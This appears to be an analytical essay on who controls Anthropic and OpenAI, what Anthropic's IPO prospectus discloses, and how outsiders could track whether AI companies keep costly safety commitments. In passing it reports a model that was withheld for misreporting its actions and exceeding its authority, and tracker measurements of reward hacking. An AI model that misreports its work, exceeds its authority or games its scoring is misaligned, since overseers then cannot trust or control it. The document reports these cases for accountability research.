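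Through Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that selling more ordinary shares won't dilute this majority. Each founder who remains has one vote within Founder LLC, so Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* calculates that any four of the seven can decide how the LLC votes. If they can't reach a majority, the LLC's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders.

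The trust controls most of the board, and the founders control most shareholder votes. In Delaware, the board normally has to propose a sale of the company or a charter amendment and shareholders have to approve it, so each side can block the other.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found no way for shareholders to do so in the charter at the time, which kept the special share in place until the trust gave it up. In October, loops also found no override in the charter, and presumed there was one in the trust's own agreement, which wasn't public.

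The prospectus has since made the position clearer. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that votes only on limited matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while a good part of the staff sides with it or stays out of the dispute.

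He also thinks the trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The directors it has chosen include the head of the drug company Novartis, a former White House official and a co-founder of Netflix. The trust protects safety commitments only if its directors would vote to delay a profitable model, and they have not publicly faced that choice.

The arrangement will also change as founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This would slow any attempt to take over the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, so the directors the trust chooses now may matter most after the people who made the original promises have left.

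### OpenAI's foundation and its staff

OpenAI had a similar structure until 2025, with a nonprofit board controlling its business. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and the board reversed its decision even though the staff had no formal vote.

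In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Before restructuring, OpenAI gave several undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance.

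On paper, OpenAI's undertakings bind more tightly than Anthropic's public benefit status. Anthropic's directors may weigh safety against profit, but OpenAI's must leave profit out of safety decisions. An official outside the company can also go to court if OpenAI breaks the undertakings. The weak point is the directors who apply them. When the structure took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, and someone who has approved a launch as a director of the company is unlikely to overrule it as a director of the foundation.

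| Move | Who can make it | Who can block or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss Anthropic's chief executive | A majority of the board | The trust, by changing its directors |
| Replace the trust's directors | The trust | On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together |
| Sell Anthropic or amend its charter | The board and shareholders together | A board majority, or the founders |
| Halt an OpenAI release on safety grounds | The foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board, by changing the committee |
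| Weaken OpenAI's undertakings | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general | The attorneys general, in court |

A board that can ignore its owners can keep its commitments at their expense, but the owners may find a way around it. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 the brand decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The next year Unilever got around the board by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales. An AI company's owners might similarly leave a safety board's powers intact but move a disputed model somewhere those powers don't apply.

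### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. The amended prospectus kept the division of control between the founders and the trust, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

The document promises little beyond the governance arrangements. It does warn investors that the company's public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts the share price in the near term. This warning will make it harder for shareholders who later complain about a delayed model to argue that they weren't informed of the risk.

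But Anthropic doesn't say in the prospectus when it would do this. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the prospectus offers no guarantee that Anthropic's safeguards will be adequate or that the company will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

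Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as ordinary engineering. He suspects that the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Even the gravest warnings tend to end with the harm to the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, for example, quotes the warning that a serious accident with any company's AI "could adversely affect our business".

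These disclosures may simply reflect how lawyers write prospectuses. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with about 15% of SpaceX's prospectus. The difference may reflect a more dangerous product, more cautious lawyers or both. Mowshowitz calls most such documents repetitive boilerplate but says some parts still matter.

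The reply explains the prospectus's warnings better than its omissions. Any careful lawyer would tell Anthropic not to guarantee its safeguards. But if its managers had a firm plan to stop training at great expense even if competitors continued, investors would want to know, and leaving it out could mislead them. The prospectus mentions no such plan, which is some evidence that there isn't one. The evidence is weak, because the general warning about abandoned opportunities might be enough to cover such a plan.

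### Why a prospectus is different from a blog post

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact or was misleading because it left one out. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly. Anthropic, its directors and the banks therefore had a financial reason to check the prospectus's statement that the trust can remove four directors.

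Damages for a false statement are much larger than California's fines. Anthropic's offering covered about 980 million shares, and damages are measured from the offer price of $83. If a false statement caused the shares to fall $10 below that price, claims could reach $9.8 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall.

This liability has two serious limits as a way of enforcing safety commitments. First, it covers only whether the prospectus was accurate when the sale took effect. An honest description of the company's intentions in November 2026 doesn't become false because managers change their minds in 2027, so the law does nothing about the time inconsistency that makes promises fail. Second, it compensates only investors, and only for their losses. If Anthropic dropped a safety commitment and its shares rose, the people who bought at $83 would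 have nothing to claim, however much danger the decision created for others.

Anthropic now also has to publish regular reports, which may be more useful than the prospectus because outsiders can compare each year's warnings with the last. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. A company that delays training over security, as Anthropic did, or whose model breaks into somebody's computers, may therefore have to disclose it.

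The company has also signed contracts that bind it in the other direction, and a supplier can sue over an unpaid bill far more easily than anyone can sue over an abandoned commitment to pause. By the time of its amended filing, the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit notes that many of these expenses are fixed while revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, so slower growth could strain Anthropic's finances.

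Anthropic could still pause under these contracts, and it could probably survive several months without a new model. Only $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. A pause of several years would be much harder, and every new contract shortens the pause the company can afford.

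### Do companies write vaguer promises when the law enforces them?

Some people worry that enforcing safety commitments makes them vaguer. A company that could be fined for missing a test has a reason to promise only "appropriate evaluation", and nobody can tell whether it has kept a promise like that. If they are right, laws like California's might gradually eliminate the precise promises that outsiders can check.

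The timing gives this argument little support. Google and OpenAI added their clauses about competitors, and Karnofsky began pushing to rewrite Anthropic's policy, months before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The framework wording behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also predates the law. Companies may have expected regulation, since California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and the EU's AI Act was already law. But competition explains the same changes even if companies didn't expect regulation.

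Fines of $1 million are also too small to explain much, since ten of them would equal less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue. Fear of lawsuits over real harm is a better explanation, because a victim's lawyers could use a precise promise to show what the company knew it should have done.

Anthropic's share sale offers better evidence that liability makes companies cautious. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident they were safe. He added that the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. As Mowshowitz reads it, the prospectus contains no commitment as firm, and neither does the current Responsible Scaling Policy.

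Investors could still sue over the listing-day promise if it was false, but they would generally have to prove that Amodei knew this or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to dismiss such broad assurances as too vague to rely on. Nolan reports that the prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the company's risks, and the promise may put more pressure on it. Still, one company's behaviour in one month is a small sample, and speeches are looser than legal documents.

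A better test is now possible, because Anthropic keeps its legally required framework separate from its voluntary policy. If the legal one is consistently less specific about the same dangers, the worry is justified. Other companies' frameworks could be compared too, and would be especially useful if those under the strictest laws turned out to be the vaguest.

Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive to be vague. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework has to cover but leaves the thresholds and tests to the company. A law could require each framework to name the test, the result that triggers action and the person who decides, and require courts to interpret any ambiguity against the company. It could also make companies publish changes several months before they take effect instead of up to 30 days afterwards, unless the changes make the rules stricter.

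## How to measure cost-bearing over time

Someone has to check, months or years later, whether a company did what it said it would. Political scientists have done this for election promises since the 1960s, and outsiders can adapt much of their method to AI companies.

### What counts as a pledge, and who decides

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries with what governments did afterwards. Parties that took office at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, and in some cases well over 80%. Voters tend to be more cynical. In 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that their MPs try to keep their promises.

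These researchers count a statement as a pledge only if someone could later gather evidence on whether the party did what it said. The strength of the language matters much less. "We support" followed by a particular tax cut is a pledge, but "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" isn't, because nobody could show that the government had failed.

The researchers then look at laws, budgets and other records and grade each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. Because the Italian and Spanish data had only two grades, the main comparisons combine full and partial fulfilment. Combining them would be too coarse for AI companies, because a company that promised six weeks of outside testing and allowed one would get the same mark as a company that allowed all six. It is better to record the number of weeks.

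Coders often disagree about what counts as a pledge. In the manuscript version, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), nine researchers independently read part of a Canadian party's manifesto. Between them they found 99 pledges, but the average agreement between any two was only 74%. When seven researchers graded 40 pledges from eight countries, pairs of them agreed 93% of the time. But a specialist on each country had already collected the evidence and given everyone the same file. The 93% therefore doesn't show that the seven would have found the same evidence on their own, and finding the evidence is the harder task with an AI company.

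Mueller compared the nine experts with more than 90 crowd workers and found that the experts had a much narrower idea of what a promise is. *Narrow but underdetermined* argues that even the narrow definition leaves more to interpretation than it appears to. People have also disagreed about whether Anthropic ever promised not to release a model ahead of its competitors'. A record of AI commitments should list such disputed statements separately and explain why they aren't in the main list, because otherwise critics will suspect that they were left out for convenience.

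The Institute for Political Science's *Igeretkutatas kodkonyv*, a Hungarian codebook, has one code for pledges that would take too complex an analysis to check and another for pledges with no available data. Both would be useful here because a coder who can't find out what happened doesn't have to guess.

### Why a fulfilment rate is not enough

A promise can be kept without any effort by whoever made it. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by opposition parties were at least partly fulfilled, although those parties held no executive power. Some of their pledges matched the government's own, and others were for uncontroversial policies that any government would have adopted.

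Promises to leave things as they are inflate the rate further. Governing parties kept 89% of these, according to Thomson and colleagues. Of the other 7,792 promises, which called for some change, governments at least partly kept 56%. Many AI commitments resemble promises to leave things as they are, because the company already runs the tests it promises to run.

Parties that govern alone keep more pledges than parties in coalitions, since nobody can block them. This is the main finding about governments, but it may be misleading for companies. Most election pledges are promises to do something, whereas the most demanding AI commitments are promises to hold something back. A chief executive whom nobody can block is as free to break such a promise as to keep it. Among companies that announced share buybacks, those with powerful chief executives followed through less.

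### A register of commitments

A register for AI companies therefore has to show what each commitment cost as well as whether the company kept it. Each entry needs seven items:

1. the exact text and its date, plus any date or event that ends it;
2. the trigger, meaning what has to happen before the company must act;
3. the likely cost of keeping it;
4. the costly tests so far;
5. what the company did each time;
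6. every revision;
7. the source, with a saved copy.

The end date matters because a commitment can expire honestly, as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) would if regulation replaced them.

Saved copies matter because companies' own accounts of their revisions leave out a great deal. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. It counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what the company had to disclose. For eight pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes in those pairs, a reader couldn't have learned from the account which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account didn't mention even the general kind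 of commitment that had changed.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where companies gave an account of their changes, they did not identify 70% of those that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that sped up research "substantially" compared with 2020–2024 rates, such as by doubling its pace. The next version dropped the years and the doubling and referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

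These percentages are less reliable than they look. Language models did the first round of coding and all the checks on it, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. When two other models recoded a sample, they agreed with him well on whether a change was material. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment was the same for every coder.

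Five sample entries show how the register would look. Two paraphrase the commitment, where a working register would use the company's own words.

| Text and date | Trigger | Cost if kept | Costly tests so far | Response | Revisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (September 2023) | Models advance faster than safeguards | Possibly years of progress | None clear | Not yet observed | Loosened in 2024, dropped in February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
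| OpenAI would spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on controlling superhuman AI (July 2023; ends July 2027) | None | Chips for training and products | About three quarterly budgets | Reportedly far short; breach unproven | None announced; team disbanded in May 2024 | OpenAI; Kahn |
| Seoul signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (May 2024) | Risk stays above the company's own threshold | An entire model | None known | Not yet observed | Allowed, with a public explanation | AGORA |
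| Paraphrase: no use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance (before February 2026) | A customer demands it | A $200 million contract and other business | Three since February 2026 | Kept each time | None | Court and press reports |
| Paraphrase: OpenAI strengthens safeguards while developing any "Critical" model (April 2025) | A model may be Critical | Delayed research | One, in August 2026 | Paused much of the work; judged its own compliance | Announced after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |

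GPT-6.1 Astra isn't in the table because OpenAI had never published the standard that the model failed to meet. Cases where a company showed restraint it hadn't promised belong in a separate list, which can still help in judging the company.

### Why an untested commitment is "not yet observed"

Two of the five entries have no known costly test. Counting them as kept would make the record look better than it is, and leaving them out would hide that they exist. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study how long patients live after an operation. Some patients are still alive when the study ends, so the researchers know only that those patients have lived at least that long.

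Their solution, survival analysis, divides time into steps and calculates the share of patients under observation at each step who survived it. Multiplying the shares gives the chance of surviving all the steps. A patient who joined late or left early counts only in the steps when they were observed.

Zhu's counts can be used to track the wording of commitments in xAI's framework, which the company revised four times between February 2025 and June 2026. A commitment counts as surviving a revision if xAI didn't weaken, remove or relocate it.

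| Revision | Commitments before it | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 41 | 98% |
| February to August 2025 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| August to December 2025 | 43 | 42 | 98% |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 50% |

Multiplying the four shares gives a commitment in the first version about a 28% chance of reaching June 2026 without being weakened, assuming old and new commitments were equally likely to change. A commitment that xAI added in August 2025 counts only in the last two rows, because nobody knows how it would have fared earlier. The estimate counts a small loosening the same as a deletion, and it covers only the text, not what xAI did.

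The same method works if each step is a costly test instead of a revision. Suppose a researcher follows 20 commitments for three years. Fourteen never face a costly test and stay in place. The other six each face one, and the companies keep three. Only half of the tested commitments survived, even though 17 of the 20 (85%) are still in place. The 14 untested commitments provide no evidence about that survival rate, so the researcher should record them as "not yet observed" until they face a test.

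Survival analysis normally assumes that cases researchers can no longer track are no more likely to fail than the rest. This assumption fails when companies go quiet about a promise they are about to miss. Most companies that silently dropped their limits on total emissions would have missed them, so silence about a commitment that has come due needs its own code. The researcher can calculate the result twice, once counting every silent case as kept and once counting it as broken.

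A company may also withdraw a commitment before any costly test occurs. Anthropic chose to end its pause commitment after about 29 months. The commitment therefore failed to last, but it still counts as untested, because nobody saw what Anthropic would have done if it had clearly required a pause.

### Counting tests as well as months

The register should give both a commitment's age and the number of costly tests it has survived, for instance "34 months, no costly tests" or "10 months, three costly tests", because the two figures measure different things. A commitment that has lasted three years may have survived a change of chief executive or a shortage of money, even if it never interfered with a launch. A commitment that has survived three costly tests in six months is better evidence of what the company will give up, but the same people may have made all three decisions with the same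 priorities.

Tests are hard to count when an episode is long. Anthropic has refused the Pentagon's demand since February 2026, which could count as one test or as ten monthly ones. A reasonable rule is to count a new test only when something gives the company a new reason to give in. That rule gives three tests: the original demand, the designation in March that punished contractors for using Claude, and the appeals court's decision in September to uphold it. Whoever keeps the register should write such rules down before looking at the cases, because counting ten tests instead of one would make the company look far more reliable.

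The entry should also show the largest cost the company has borne, because many small sacrifices don't show that it would make a large one.

### How much should each test change your mind?

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is committed. She assumes that a committed company passes each costly test with probability 0.95, and an uncommitted one with probability 0.70, because even an uncommitted company often has other reasons to keep its word. Each pass then multiplies the odds of commitment by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After four passes, the odds rise from 1 to about 3.4, a probability of 77%. After eight passes, the probability is 92%.

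If the tests are cheap, nearly every company passes them. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, each pass multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

| Tests passed | Costly tests, starting at 50% | Costly tests, starting at 20% | Cheap tests, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 77% | 46% | 51% |
| 8 | 92% | 74% | 52% |

The middle column is for readers who expect companies to abandon their commitments. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They thought investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Someone who found this convincing might start at 20%, and would need four or five more passes to reach any given level of confidence than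 someone who started at 50%.

A failure changes the estimate much more than a pass does. A committed company fails 5% of tests and an uncommitted one fails 30%, so one failure divides the odds that a company is committed by six. If a company passes four tests and fails the fifth, the probability that it is committed drops from 77% to 36%, which is lower than before the first test.

All these probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has enough data to estimate them. They would also change with the stakes. If a test required such a large sacrifice that committed companies passed it 85% of the time and uncommitted companies 25%, a single pass would raise the estimated probability that a company is committed from 50% to 77%, as much as four ordinary passes would.

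The calculation also wrongly treats the tests as independent. OpenAI's two pauses and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra all came within about three months, under the same managers and while regulators were investigating the company. If four passes have a single cause, they should count as closer to one pass, which raises the observer's probability from 50% to only 58%. Passes that come years apart, or under different chief executives, deserve closer to full weight.

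### How could a company game the register?

A company that knew about the register could build up passes on easy tests. Even with the probabilities used for low-cost tests, 50 passes would raise the estimate from 50% to 62% if each counted as independent. The company could also exaggerate what its sacrifices cost. Estimating the cost before the test, from competitors' behaviour rather than the company's announcement, would make both tricks harder.

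No scoring rule can detect a company that keeps every modest promise while it waits for one very valuable chance to break its word. This is another reason to show the largest cost the company has borne beside the estimate.

Companies can also make commitments harder to find by moving them. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and that it never linked the commitments to that document in its account of the revision. Anthropic's changelog for the document describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

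The simplest way for a company to avoid breaking promises is to make few of them. If the register only counted broken promises, Anthropic would look worse than Mistral, which had no safety framework to break when the Future of Life Institute graded it. The register could instead list every company under every important subject, such as outside testing or protecting model weights, and leave the cell blank where a company has promised nothing. It could also record what that company did when a competitor's commitment was tested.

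*AI companies commitments*, a forum post about tracking companies' promises, recommends that when a measure would be expensive and useless for one company alone, the company should commit to it on condition that the others do too. Such conditional promises are sensible, but their conditions may never be met. The trigger column should therefore show how often each condition has been met, so that readers can recognise a promise that is unlikely ever to require action.

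### Small numbers and secret costs

A few passes can easily be luck. With the probabilities above, an uncommitted company has a 24% chance of passing four costly tests in a row. If all twelve companies with published frameworks were uncommitted and each faced four tests, about three would probably pass them all. Anyone who looked only at those three would conclude they were different from the rest. The chance of passing eight tests by luck is only about 6%, but no AI company is likely to have faced eight separate, well-documented tests.

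Pooling companies gives a larger sample but hides the differences between them that an outsider wants to know about. It is better to publish the individual cases and let readers see how few there are.

Many costs will stay secret unless auditors or evaluators inside the company can confirm them. When nobody can confirm the costs, the register should give a range. For example, if nobody can tell whether four kept promises were costly, the estimate is between 51% and 77%, and nobody knows enough to choose a single number within that range.

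### What existing trackers contain

Several organisations already collect parts of what such a register needs.

| Tracker | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* | Published frameworks, with dates, and signatories that had published none | What companies did under them |
| The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker | Whether the sixteen signatories did what they had agreed | Costs, and results after the deadline |
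| The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower | Edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones | A measure of how often changes weaken a promise |
| Zhu's archive | Saved texts and coded changes | Costs and conduct |
| ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* | Broken promises and contradictory statements | Kept promises |
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Independent tests of how models behave | Any link to what companies promised |

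The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen Seoul signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of their commitment. That result helps assess the least demanding part, publishing an adequate framework on time, but it can't show whether a company would give up a dangerous model.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists only companies' failures and inconsistencies, so readers can't tell from the list how often companies keep their commitments. The list also mixes commitments with opinions. One entry contrasts Dario Amodei's warnings about AI with what ControlAI describes as lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California. That may be hypocritical, but the warnings were opinions, so the entry isn't evidence of a broken commitment.

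Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests models rather than promises, but its results could help fill in the response column. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for misreporting its actions and exceeding its authority, faults that are related to reward hacking but distinct from it. The result is encouraging about the newer model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI held that model to the standard it applied to GPT-6.1 Astra.

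None of these trackers records what a company gave up to keep a promise. Adding that for all 710 commitment entries in Zhu's archive would take an enormous amount of work, and most of them would never require a company to give up much. A small team could start with the few dozen that might delay a launch, lose the company a large customer or take computing power away from products. Each quarter, two people could separately estimate these losses and publish their disagreements before anyone knows which commitments will be tested next.
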